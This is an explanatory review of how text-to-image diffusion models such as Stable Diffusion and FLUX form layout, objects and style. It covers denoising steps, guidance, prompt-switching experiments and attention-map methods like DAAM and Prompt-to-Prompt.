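# How text-to-image models build a picture: reading layout, objects and style from layers and denoising steps

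## How a text-to-image model makes a picture, and what can be recorded on the way

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most open models, whose weights anyone can download, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, a well-known example first released in August 2022, follows the three-part design described by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a denoising network repeatedly removes noise from a compressed version of the picture (the latent), and a decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

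Because the weights are public, a researcher can stop the program at any point and copy out the network's intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers hope to learn from them where in the network, and when in the process, a picture acquires its layout (which things are where), its objects and its style.

### One prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.4

Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook by Jonathan Whitaker, runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 piece by piece on the prompt "A watercolor painting of an otter". The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 49,408, and pads the sequence to a fixed length of 77. It then turns each token into a list of 768 numbers and adds to it a second list that encodes the token's position.

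These lists go into the text encoder, which comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder again outputs 77 lists of 768 numbers, but each list now also depends on the tokens before it. When Whitaker replaces the token for "puppy" in "A picture of a puppy", the outputs before that token stay the same, and all the outputs from it onward change, including those for the padding.

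The picture starts as a latent, a 64 by 64 grid with 4 channels, filled with random numbers. Each grid position corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in the finished 512 by 512 image. The latent has 16,384 numbers and the finished colour image has 786,432, so the latent is 48 times smaller. The random numbers come from a seeded generator, so anyone can repeat a run exactly or with one thing changed.

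In the notebook's run, the denoising loop then steps through 30 of the 1,000 noise levels used in training, from the noisiest down. At each step, the network receives the current latent, the noise level and the text encoder's output, and it returns an estimate of the noise as a grid the same size as the latent. A small routine called the sampler subtracts part of that estimate from the latent and passes the result to the next step. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

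The decoder adds some of the finest texture in a Stable Diffusion picture. Rombach and colleagues designed the compression to remove fine detail that viewers barely notice, so that the denoising network could use its capacity for content. Researchers therefore cannot find this texture by studying the denoising network's blocks or steps.

### What the network predicts

During training the program takes a real image's latent and mixes noise into it:

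$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set their proportions at noise level $t$. From the finished image to the noisy end, $\alpha_t$ falls from close to 1 to close to 0, while $\sigma_t$ rises from close to 0 to close to 1. Papers scale this mixture differently. Whitaker's notebook uses $x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$ with $\sigma$ as high as about 14, and dividing this by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ gives the same mixture. The picture's share at that level is about 0.07, so even the noisiest training examples held a faint trace of an image. Some papers count $t$ upward towards noise and others towards the picture, so "early" here always means near pure noise and "late" means near the finished image.

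Given $x_t$, the network can learn to output any of three things. Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts the noise. A network can also predict the clean image directly, and either answer yields the other by rearranging the formula:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t \hat{\epsilon}}{\alpha_t}$$

The third option is to predict the velocity, a mixture of the two. Newer models such as FLUX mix picture and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and predict the direction along it, $v = \epsilon - x_0$. The predicted clean image is then $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\hat{v}$. So whichever of the three the network outputs, one can compute its predicted clean image at every step, decode it, and look at it.

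Such pictures need careful interpretation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the ideal noise prediction as the mean of all the noise that could have produced $x_t$. The matching clean image is likewise an average of every picture compatible with $x_t$. Many pictures are compatible at an early step, so even a perfect network would output a blur. An early blur is therefore weak evidence about how a particular network works. Whitaker also warns that the predicted clean image, which most "progress videos" show, can change drastically between early steps while the latent changes only a little.

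The three targets are mathematically interchangeable, but the network has to do different work to predict each one. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, embedded two-dimensional data in spaces of up to 512 dimensions and trained the same small network, 256 units wide, on each target. At 512 dimensions, only the network that predicted clean data gave reasonable results. Their explanation is that real images occupy a thin slice of the space of possible images while noise fills all of it, so a network that predicts noise has to carry the noise through every layer. They expect the difficulty to be milder in a compressed latent. It probably does not disappear, though, so activations from Stable Diffusion or FLUX are likely to contain a good deal of information about the noise that has nothing to do with the picture.

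### Guidance

A diffusion model that simply conditions on the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

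When the guidance scale $s$ is 0, the prompt has no effect, and when $s$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the result moves past the prompted prediction, away from the unprompted one. The notebook uses $s = 7.5$, which is 6.5 in Ho and Salimans's version of the formula, where $w = s - 1$. One network can make both predictions because its training sometimes omits the caption. For version 1.4, the caption was omitted 10% of the time, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*.

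Bayes' rule explains why guidance works. If both predictions were exact, their difference would give, up to sign and scale, the direction in which the latent becomes easier to recognise as a match for the caption. Real networks are not exact, and Ho and Salimans note that the result need not correspond to any actual classifier. Stronger guidance also reduces variety, giving more typical pictures that resemble each other more.

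The model runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, so there are two sets of activations to record. A report of "the activation at step 10" is therefore incomplete without the run it came from.

### Two designs for the denoising network

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image grid in stages to a small bottleneck and then enlarges it again. Its blocks combine convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions, with attention layers, which let distant positions exchange information. The prompt enters through cross-attention, in which each image position draws on the 77 token outputs. Skip connections copy activations directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Information can therefore bypass the bottleneck, so failing to find something there does not show that the network has lost it.

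Most recent open models have replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks that all work at one resolution. *TexTailor* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX, Qwen-Image and Hunyuan Image as models that use one variety, the multimodal diffusion transformer (MMDiT). An MMDiT puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets them all attend to one another, so text and image influence each other.

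Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, describe how this works in FLUX.1. Each block computes an update and adds it to what came in:

$$X^{\ell+1} = X^{\ell} + R_\ell$$

The running total $X$ is the residual stream. FLUX.1 begins with double-stream blocks, in which text and image have separate streams that interact only through joint attention, followed by single-stream blocks, which process both with shared weights. The prompt enters the network both as text tokens from T5 and as a single summary vector from CLIP, which is combined with the noise level in a signal that adjusts every block. Deleting the text tokens in one place therefore does not remove the prompt from the network.

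| | U-Net | MMDiT |
|---|---|---|
| Image grid | Shrinks to a bottleneck, then grows back | Same resolution throughout |
| How the prompt enters | Cross-attention to the text encoder's output | Joint attention over text and image tokens |
| Text representation during denoising | Fixed | Changes from block to block and step to step |
| Usual training target | Noise | Velocity |
| Open models | Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, FLUX.1, Qwen-Image, Hunyuan Image |

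The third row matters most for what follows. In a U-Net, the text representations stay fixed, so one can study how the image features use them. In an MMDiT, a concept such as "otter" may be represented in the text tokens, the image tokens, or both, and this division can change as the computation proceeds. There is no good reason to assume that a finding from one design applies to the other.

### Blocks by steps

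The same network runs at every denoising step, so its activations form a grid. Blocks lie along one axis, from shallow (near the network's input) to deep (near its output), and denoising steps lie along the other, from early to late. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks, and Konovalova and colleagues run its [dev] version for 28 steps, giving 1,596 cells per picture. Each cell holds a list of numbers for every image token and every text token.

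Each study covers only some of the layers and denoising steps, such as one layer across all steps, all layers at one step, or a few combinations of the two. Much of the apparent disagreement between papers may come from these different choices. Comparing results by step number can also mislead, because step 10 of 30 and step 10 of 50 fall at different noise levels. Comparing them by noise level is safer.

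The direct way to fill the grid is to record activations while the model generates a picture. The other way is to start from an existing photograph, encode it, add noise to a chosen level, run the network once and record the outputs of several blocks. *Pre-trained Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Are Versatile Representation Learners for Control* (2024) does this with Stable Diffusion to obtain visual inputs for robot control. The advantage of a photograph is that people can label what is in it. The drawback is that the activations describe how the network processes an existing picture, which may differ from how it generates a new one.

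### Reading an activation and changing it

Suppose a small model, called a probe, can predict from the activations in one cell whether the picture will contain a dog. This correlation shows that the information is available in that cell, but the network may not use it there. The probe may even partly infer "dog" itself by combining simpler features.

Testing whether the information affects the picture requires changing it and comparing the results. The crudest way is to edit the prompt, while finer interventions change what happens inside the network. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a prompt edit. Adding a phrase about Pixar to a prompt for a bunny made the Stable Diffusion picture more cartoonish without changing the animal's pose, a first hint that style and layout can vary separately.

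*SHIFT* contains both kinds of evidence. Konovalova and colleagues ran FLUX.1 on pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and recorded the text stream after selected double-stream blocks. To read these activations, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. To change them, they computed the average difference between the groups and added or subtracted this direction in later runs. When they subtracted the direction for nudity in FLUX.1[schnell], a version distilled to run in four steps, an automatic detector's count of exposed body parts over a standard set of 4,703 prompts fell from 612 to 105. This shows that the direction influences the picture, which the classifier alone could not have shown.

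Interventions can also mislead. Li and colleagues removed blocks one at a time from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX and found that removing any one of most middle blocks did little harm. Those blocks may still contribute to the picture, because the residual stream carries earlier results past the gap and later blocks may make up for what is missing. A large effect can be just as hard to interpret. Overwriting an activation with zeros gives the following blocks input unlike anything in training, which may be enough to make the picture fall apart. Experiments are more convincing when researchers make a small, specific change, predict a specific result, and check that the rest of the picture remains intact.

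### Three things called hierarchy

Work on these models often describes them as hierarchical, and the word covers at least three separate claims.

The coarse-to-fine claim is that early denoising steps settle the broad arrangement and late steps settle the details. One can test it along the step axis of the grid, for instance by switching prompts partway through a run. The word "hierarchy" sometimes implies even less than this coarse-to-fine order, as when Rombach and colleagues call a diffusion model a "hierarchy of denoising autoencoders" and mean little more than a sequence of them.

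The claim that features go from simple to abstract is about depth within a single denoising step. It comes from image classifiers, where shallow layers respond to edges and textures and deep layers respond to whole objects. A denoising network outputs a full grid of noise or velocity values instead of a label, so it must turn any abstraction it builds back into detail before the last block. Li and colleagues report roughly the reverse order for MMDiTs, with meaning in the shallower blocks and fine detail in the deeper ones. They call these "earlier" and "later" blocks, which is easy to misread as referring to denoising steps.

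The whole-to-part claim is about concepts. A face contains eyes, a street contains houses, and the model's internal representation might reflect that containment. A hierarchy of kinds, such as terriers among dogs, would be a different structure. Neither axis of the grid is enough to show that the model represents containment, because it could fix the position of a face early and draw the eyes late without representing that the eyes belong to the face. Evidence for whole-to-part structure would have to link the concepts themselves, for example by showing that moving the represented face also moves the eyes, while altering the eyes doesn't move the face.

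## What successive denoising steps settle

Researchers can test the coarse-to-fine claim without looking inside the network. They can decode the predicted clean image at every denoising step and watch it develop, or change the prompt partway through a run and see which parts of the picture follow the new wording. Much of this work dates from 2023 and 2024 and used Stable Diffusion's U-Net, so its results need checking against newer models.

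### Watching the predicted clean image

The predicted clean image at each step is a preview of the finished picture. Early previews are blurry averages of many possible pictures. They are also unreliable, because computing the clean latent from the predicted noise multiplies any error in that noise by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$. At Stable Diffusion's noisiest level this ratio is about 14, so an error of 0.05 in the noise causes an error of 0.7 in the clean latent. When the ratio has fallen to 0.1, the same noise error causes an error of only 0.005.

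The previews still show roughly when the content becomes recognisable. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) decoded them at every step on three recent models and used CLIP to score how well each one matched the prompt. The score rose steeply over the first 10 to 20% of the run and then levelled off. The curve bent most sharply 11% of the way through for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then the previews showed the main layout.

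I would not read these percentages as exact dates for layout, though.

CLIP scores how well a whole picture matches a whole sentence, and it is poor at telling "left of" from "right of", so the curve mostly tracks recognisable content. Yu and Lu used the timing to choose which steps to train, and their training method outperformed a competing one. However, both methods used the same steps, so the result does not confirm the timing. A preview can also fail to show layout information that the network already contains. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that internal features predict the layout at the first step, before the output shows anything coherent.

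Park, Ju and Lee (2024), in *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process*, tried to find out which regions matter at each step. They used a latent diffusion model with a CLIP text encoder and 30 denoising steps. At a chosen step, they hid random parts of the latent, ran the network again, and measured how much the structure of its output changed. They averaged the results over many masks to produce a heat map. Maps from early steps highlighted the heads of a horse and an astronaut, or the handlebars of a bicycle, and maps from later steps spread over the bodies and the background.

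They also bunched the 30 steps either early, in roughly the noisiest 30% of the noise levels, or late, in the cleanest 20%. On 50 prompts of the form "car moving down the street", they scored how strongly each picture reflected the subject, the relation and the object. The object score was 17.61 with even spacing, 18.51 with early bunching and 17.98 with late bunching. Because it rose in both cases, the test doesn't show whether objects are settled early or late. Bunching also forces the sampler to take large jumps through the rest of the run, which may change the picture for purely numerical reasons. The scores therefore add little to the heat maps, which are suggestive. Park and colleagues concede that some of their readings of the pictures are subjective.

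### Why coarse structure comes first

This order can be explained without reference to a neural network. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across the picture. Frequency 1 is one broad swing from light to dark, such as a bright sky over dark ground, while hair and bark need high frequencies. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) explains that in natural images the power, or squared strength, at frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency, so as noise increases, it obscures the finest detail first and the broadest structure last. Denoising reverses this order, recovering the broadest structure first and the finest detail last.

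Suppose the clean image has power $100/f^2$ and the noise has power 1. In the mixture $\alpha x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$ these become $100\alpha^2/f^2$ and $\sigma^2$, which are equal at

$$f = \frac{10\,\alpha}{\sigma}$$

Below this frequency the image is stronger than the noise, and above it the noise wins. If the spectrum is all one knows about the image, the best linear estimate of the clean image keeps a share of each frequency equal to the image's share of the total power:

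$$\frac{100/f^2}{100/f^2 + (\sigma/\alpha)^2}$$

| $\sigma/\alpha$ | Frequency where image equals noise | Share kept at $f=1$ | Share kept at $f=10$ | Share kept at $f=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

A filter with these weights would give previews that sharpen over time, although it contains no information about dogs or streets. A real network does better because it has learned what pictures look like. Still, any competent denoiser would produce previews that go from blurry to sharp, so this progression is weak evidence that the network represents a picture hierarchically.

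Stable Diffusion denoises latents rather than pixels, so the argument applies to it only if latents have a similar spectrum. *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) takes this as a reasonable assumption. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) measured the spectrum and found a similar rapid decay in the latents of modern image and video models. The numbers change with the grid size. A 64 by 64 latent has no frequency above 32 along either axis, so if it had the spectrum given earlier, the image would be stronger than the noise at every frequency up to that limit once $\sigma/\alpha$ fell below about 0.31.

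Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, checked the order on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They found that low frequencies, which they defined as the lowest 20% of the spectrum, approached their final form faster than the rest. Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that noise is weak at each individual frequency, so most of the damage comes from the factor that shrinks the image. But that factor shrinks all frequencies equally, so it cannot explain why some recover first. The ratio of image to noise explains their measurements much better.

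*Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) gives a finer measure for models that predict velocity. For each frequency band, it takes the squared difference between the preview and the finished latent, divides by the band's final power, and subtracts the result from 1. This measure approaches 1 early in the low bands and only at the very end in the highest.

However, the frequency argument predicts that broad features settle before fine ones, which is not quite the same as layout settling before style. A sepia tint is part of a picture's style but has a very low frequency, while the exact position of a distant bird is part of the layout but depends on high frequencies.

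### Changing the prompt partway

Prompt switching starts a run with one prompt and finishes it with another, keeping the same starting noise. If the finished picture has the first prompt's layout and the second prompt's textures, the layout was probably settled before the switch. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found, with a U-Net, that when two prompts give very different pictures, switching early can leave almost nothing of the first, and switching late may bring in too little of the second.

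In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) divided Stable Diffusion 1.4's 1,000 noise levels into ten equal stages and changed the prompt in some of them. Adding "yarn" to a prompt for a sphere during the first 20% of the run changed the background's layout and colours but not the sphere. Adding it from 20 to 40% blurred the sphere's outline, and from 40 to 80% made the texture more distinct. In the last 20%, it gave the sphere a woolly surface and dulled its reflections. They concluded that layout comes first, then content, then material and style.

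When a picture's style is settled can depend on the artist named in the prompt. Removing "Monet" between 50 and 80% of the way through denoising took away the picture's brushstrokes, while removing "Picasso" over the same stretch did very little. When the names were removed during the first half instead, the Monet picture changed its content but kept its style, and the Picasso picture lost its style. This makes sense if Monet's style is mostly brushwork and Picasso's is mostly shapes.

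Zhang and colleagues also tested 30 attribute-object pairs, such as "origami" and "cake", with ten each for material, style and layout. A change in a single stage often had no visible effect, so they strengthened it until other attributes began to change. That makes the stages harder to compare, because the change may have been stronger in some than in others.

In *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023) changed a word in the prompt up to twice during one run of Stable Diffusion. They began with a prompt for two balls on a street, then switched to pyramids. The pyramids kept the balls' layout and background. A third word, introduced later, changed the surface texture. In their 50-step runs, the switches came after 6 and 16 steps, give or take one. This suggests that the first 6 or so steps settle layout, the next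 10 settle object shape, and the remaining 34 settle fine detail. The best switching points varied somewhat with the prompt and the seed.

The early steps clearly do a lot to fix the layout, but these experiments make it look more final than it is. In cross-attention, each prompt token supplies a key, which helps decide where the token is used, and a value, which is the content it contributes there. Patashnik and colleagues took only the values from the new word and kept the old word's keys for the whole run, so the first prompt still influenced the layout after the switch. When they replaced both, the layout was preserved less well. In one example that switched from a bird to a kitten, the picture ended up with two kittens, only one of them in the bird's place.

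### The end-of-sentence token

CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so the token that marks the end of the sentence is the first to carry information from the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fills the unused places with more of these end tokens. Yi and colleagues took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and swapped the end tokens within each pair while leaving the words in place.

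The pictures tended to follow the end tokens. On a test in which a vision model answers questions about the picture, they scored 0.444 for matching the prompt that supplied the end tokens and 0.333 for matching the prompt that supplied the words. The CLIP scores were 0.276 and 0.236, respectively. The effect was strongest for the object's overall shape, while colours and textures from the original words often remained. Swapping the end tokens during only the first few of the 50 steps worked nearly as well as swapping them throughout.

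End tokens dominate partly because there are so many of them. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt so that fewer end tokens fitted, the pictures matched the words more closely. The result also depends on an encoder that processes text in one direction. FLUX.1 takes its text tokens from T5, whose encoder lets every token draw on every other, so there is little reason to expect its end token to dominate in the same way.

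Yi and colleagues then removed the prompt for the last part of the run. They generated 30,000 pictures from captions in MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption. They repeated the test with two samplers, DDIM in 50 steps and DPM-Solver in 25.

| Part of the run without the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM | Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM | PixArt-alpha, DDIM | PixArt-alpha, DPM-Solver |
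|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 30.7 |
| Last 40% | 30.9 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 30.7 |
| Last 60% | 30.5 | 31.1 | 19.6 | 29.4 |
| Last 80% | 28.2 | 29.7 | 15.0 | 20.6 |
| All | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 14.9 |

For both versions of Stable Diffusion, the first 40% of the steps were enough to convey nearly everything in the caption that CLIP can detect. PixArt-alpha, a diffusion transformer, lost much more with DDIM, but switching to DPM-Solver closed most of that gap when the last 60% of the steps ran without the prompt. The sampler can evidently matter as much as the architecture, so a claim that "the text stops mattering after step 20" means little unless it specifies both. CLIP would also miss many changes in texture, so the table cannot show that the text has no effect on detail in the late steps.

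### Newer models and a wider range of concepts

These four studies are old for this field. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, have since run a much larger prompt-switching experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. They started with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switched at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then judged whether the person in the finished image looked old. They repeated this for every step and over several seeds to get the probability that a concept introduced at a given step still appears in the image. They tested about 800 descriptions, and chose starting noise that did not already lead to the concept.

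The resulting curves show how late each concept can be added. Weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early on all five models, while people's age and gender could be added as late as the middle of the run. Concepts had to be added earlier on models that follow a straight path from noise to image, such as FLUX.1-dev, than on the older diffusion models. Differences in the models' noise schedules may explain part of that gap.

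Style had one of the earliest deadlines. This seems to contradict *ProSpect*, probably because the two papers use the word "style" differently. Sammani and colleagues count sketch, painting and realistic photograph as styles, which affect the whole picture. The clearest case of late style in *ProSpect* was Monet's brushstrokes, which are fine texture. Both results fit the frequency argument, and neither supports a general rule that style comes last.

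Frequency cannot explain all of the timing, though. The deadline for adding a horse to a living room came unusually early, and moving a concept from an outdoor scene to an indoor one could alone change its deadline. A horse has much the same spatial frequencies in either place, so the deadline must also depend on how well the horse fits the scene the model has begun to draw, which reflects what the model has learned about which things go together.

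### Early changes have more time to grow

All the prompt experiments face the same objection. A change made at step 5 of 50 passes through 45 more steps, each of which can enlarge it, while a change made at step 45 passes through only five. An early edit might therefore rearrange the whole picture even if the early steps had no special role in layout.

The objection can be put in a formula. Suppose a small change $\delta_s$ enters the latent with $s$ steps left, and let $J_k$ be the matrix that describes how the step with $k$ steps left alters small changes. The change in the finished latent is then approximately

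$$\delta_0 \approx J_1 J_2 \cdots J_s\, \delta_s$$

The experimenter sees only $\delta_0$, which mixes the size of the original push with the later steps' effect on it. Leaving the prompt switched makes the two even harder to separate, because an early switch also gives the new text more steps in which to push.

In one test, Yi and colleagues withheld the prompt at the start of the run, supplied it later, and compared the result with the picture from an ordinary run. Most of the loss of similarity came from withholding the prompt in the first 20 of the 50 steps. The comparison has a serious problem, because a picture can differ completely from the ordinary run's and still match the prompt. The test therefore mostly shows that the run took a different course.

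Stronger evidence comes from the guidance term, the scaled difference between the prompted and unprompted noise predictions, which Yi and colleagues also measured at each step of a run. It shrank as the run went on. This term measures the text's influence directly at each step, before later steps can amplify it, so the text does have a stronger influence early in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The measurement doesn't show that this influence acts on layout in particular.

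Growth alone could explain why an early edit makes a large difference, but not why the pyramids appear where the balls would have been. Patashnik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the prompt's representation instead of substituting a related word, and got less varied shapes. That counts somewhat against the idea that any disturbance would have the same effect, although a proper control would match the size of the random disturbance to that of the word substitution and repeat the comparison at every step.

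Limiting the change to a short window also helps, because the new text then applies for the same number of steps wherever the window falls. Zhang and colleagues' "yarn" test came close to this. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) uses such windows while the 4B and 9B versions of FLUX.2-Klein edit an existing picture. Its controls vary the text and the source picture separately, to avoid confusing the effect of when a change is made with the effect of what is changed. A window solves only part of the problem, because early changes still have more steps afterwards in which to grow.

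The network keeps no memory between steps, and with a simple sampler such as DDIM, only the latent passes from one step to the next. If the whole prompt changes partway through and the old layout survives, the latent must have contained that layout at the moment of the switch. Even the best of these experiments cannot show which blocks put the layout there, or whether later steps use it as a layout or only sharpen the shapes already in the latent.

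## Attention maps and what they locate

Attention layers are the natural place to look for the way words become tied to places in the picture, which prompt switching does not show. These layers compute a weight for each pair of image position and prompt token. Plotting a word's weights on the picture's grid often shows the outline of the object it names.

### From weights to a heatmap

In a cross-attention layer, each image position supplies a list of numbers called a query, and each prompt token supplies a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key and uses the results to mix the values:

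$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

$Q$ has one row per image position, $K$ and $V$ have one row per token, and $d$ is the dimension of each query vector. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so every row of $A$ sums to 1. Row $i$ gives the weight of each token's value in the output at position $i$.

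Take a picture with only two positions, left and right, and a prompt with three tokens, "bear", "and" and "bird". Suppose the scores, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, are 1.79, 0 and 1.10 for the left position and 0, 0 and 2.08 for the right. Their exponentials are about 6, 1 and 3, and 1, 1 and 8. Dividing each by its row's total of 10 gives the attention matrix:

| | "bear" | "and" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
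| Left | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The "bear" column, 0.6 and 0.1, is the heatmap for "bear", which is bright on the left and dark on the right. The map for "bird" is brighter on the right, and the map for "and" is flat. Only the rows have to sum to 1, so a word's map can be bright everywhere or nowhere.

Stable Diffusion applies attention on grids of 64 by 64, 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8, according to *One-to-More* (2026), so a map has between 64 and 4,096 cells. Each layer contains several heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different learned weights. One word therefore has a separate map for every head in every layer at every denoising step.

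### DAAM

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined all these maps into one per word. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps, works as follows:

1. Generate a picture and save the cross-attention weights from every head, layer and denoising step.
2. Take the chosen word's column from each matrix and arrange it on that layer's grid.
3. Enlarge every map to the size of the picture, using smooth interpolation.
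4. Add the enlarged maps together.
5. To get a sharp outline, keep only the pixels whose total is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the map's highest value.

If $\tilde{A}$ is an enlarged map, then the heatmap for word $k$ at pixel $(x,y)$ is

$$D_k(x,y) = \sum_{\text{steps, layers, heads}} \tilde{A}_k(x,y)$$

and the outline contains the pixels where $D_k(x,y) \ge \tau \max D_k$.

Tang and colleagues tested the outlines on pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made in 30 steps. They used 100 captions from MS-COCO and another 100 in which they had randomly swapped the nouns. Two annotators traced the objects by hand. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the objects.

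The comparison included STEGO, which divides pictures into regions without training on labelled outlines, and two models trained on such outlines. Mask2Former can segment only the 80 object classes labelled in MS-COCO, while CLIPSeg accepts any description.

| Method | Original captions, 80 classes | Original captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
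| Whole picture as the outline | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, $\tau = 0.4$ | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |

These scores are good for weights that were not trained to outline objects, although DAAM has an advantage over STEGO because it is given the nouns to look for. The small drop for swapped nouns suggests that the maps do not depend much on familiar combinations of objects.

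Only things with edges can be outlined, so Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate maps for other kinds of words. Nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", and numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". However, the raters were judging whether the maps looked plausible, so a map for "running" that covers a runner's legs could score well even if the word had no effect on how the legs were drawn.

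Overlap between the maps of different words was also linked to the model's mistakes. Prompts that named two related things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, produced both 52% of the time, compared with 61% for unrelated pairs. The two words' maps overlapped more for related pairs, with an average score of 46.7 against 22.9, and pictures with heavy overlap were much less likely to be correct. The overlap may cause these failures, or it may result from them, because if the model has drawn only one animal, both words have only that animal to match.

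DAAM adds up the maps from all the denoising steps, so the result cannot show when a word's location in the image was settled. Leaving out steps or layers lowered the segmentation score, which is a reason to add them all for a good outline, but not for studying timing. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a tool that separates the steps and compares how the maps of different words develop. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) separates the attention heads instead and selects those that respond most to a given concept.

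### Copying the maps into another run

The best-known causal test slightly predates DAAM. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) worked with Imagen, a Google model that generates a 64 by 64 pixel picture and then enlarges it with two more diffusion models. They changed only the first of the three models, since it determines most of the composition.

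Their method runs two prompts side by side from the same starting noise. At each step, the second run computes its own values but takes its attention weights from the first:

$$\text{output} = A_{\text{old}}\,V_{\text{new}}$$

Each position therefore draws on the same places in the prompt in the same proportions, but one of those places now holds a different word. When the prompt changed from "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake", the cake kept its shape and surroundings, and the lemons in the corner became pumpkins. The new prompt gave a quite different picture with the same starting noise but without the copied weights, which shows that the noise alone was not preserving the layout.

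Hertz and colleagues also varied the share of steps in which they copied the weights, from none to all. Copying for longer kept the picture closer to the original, sometimes too close. When they replaced "bicycle" with "car" and copied the weights throughout, the picture still showed a bicycle. Stopping partway let the later steps change the shape, while the layout stayed much the same.

Two further edits acted on single words. Copying only the weights for "butterfly" preserved the butterfly while the rest of the scene changed, and multiplying the weights for "fluffy" by a chosen factor made a ball more or less fluffy. The evidence for all of this is example pictures, without scores over a large set of prompts, so it shows that the effect exists but not how reliable it is.

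### What self-attention adds

Copied cross-attention weights may carry more than layout. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers on the maps from Stable Diffusion 1.5. For prompts about ten different animals, a classifier could usually name the animal from the map for the animal word, with an average accuracy of 98% for sheep and 95% for dogs. It might have recognised the animal's outline. But a classifier could also identify colours from the map for the colour word in prompts such as "a red car", with an accuracy of 76% for red and 93% for orange, and outline cannot explain those results.

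The layer computes a word's attention map partly from that word's key, so the pattern of weights can identify the word. The map for "car" also contained some information about the colour, probably because the text encoder had already mixed information about the adjective into the noun's representation.

Copying such a map can therefore carry over information about the old word as well as the old layout. When Liu and colleagues copied the maps in every cross-attention layer, a dog turned only partly into a rabbit, and a black car did not turn coral.

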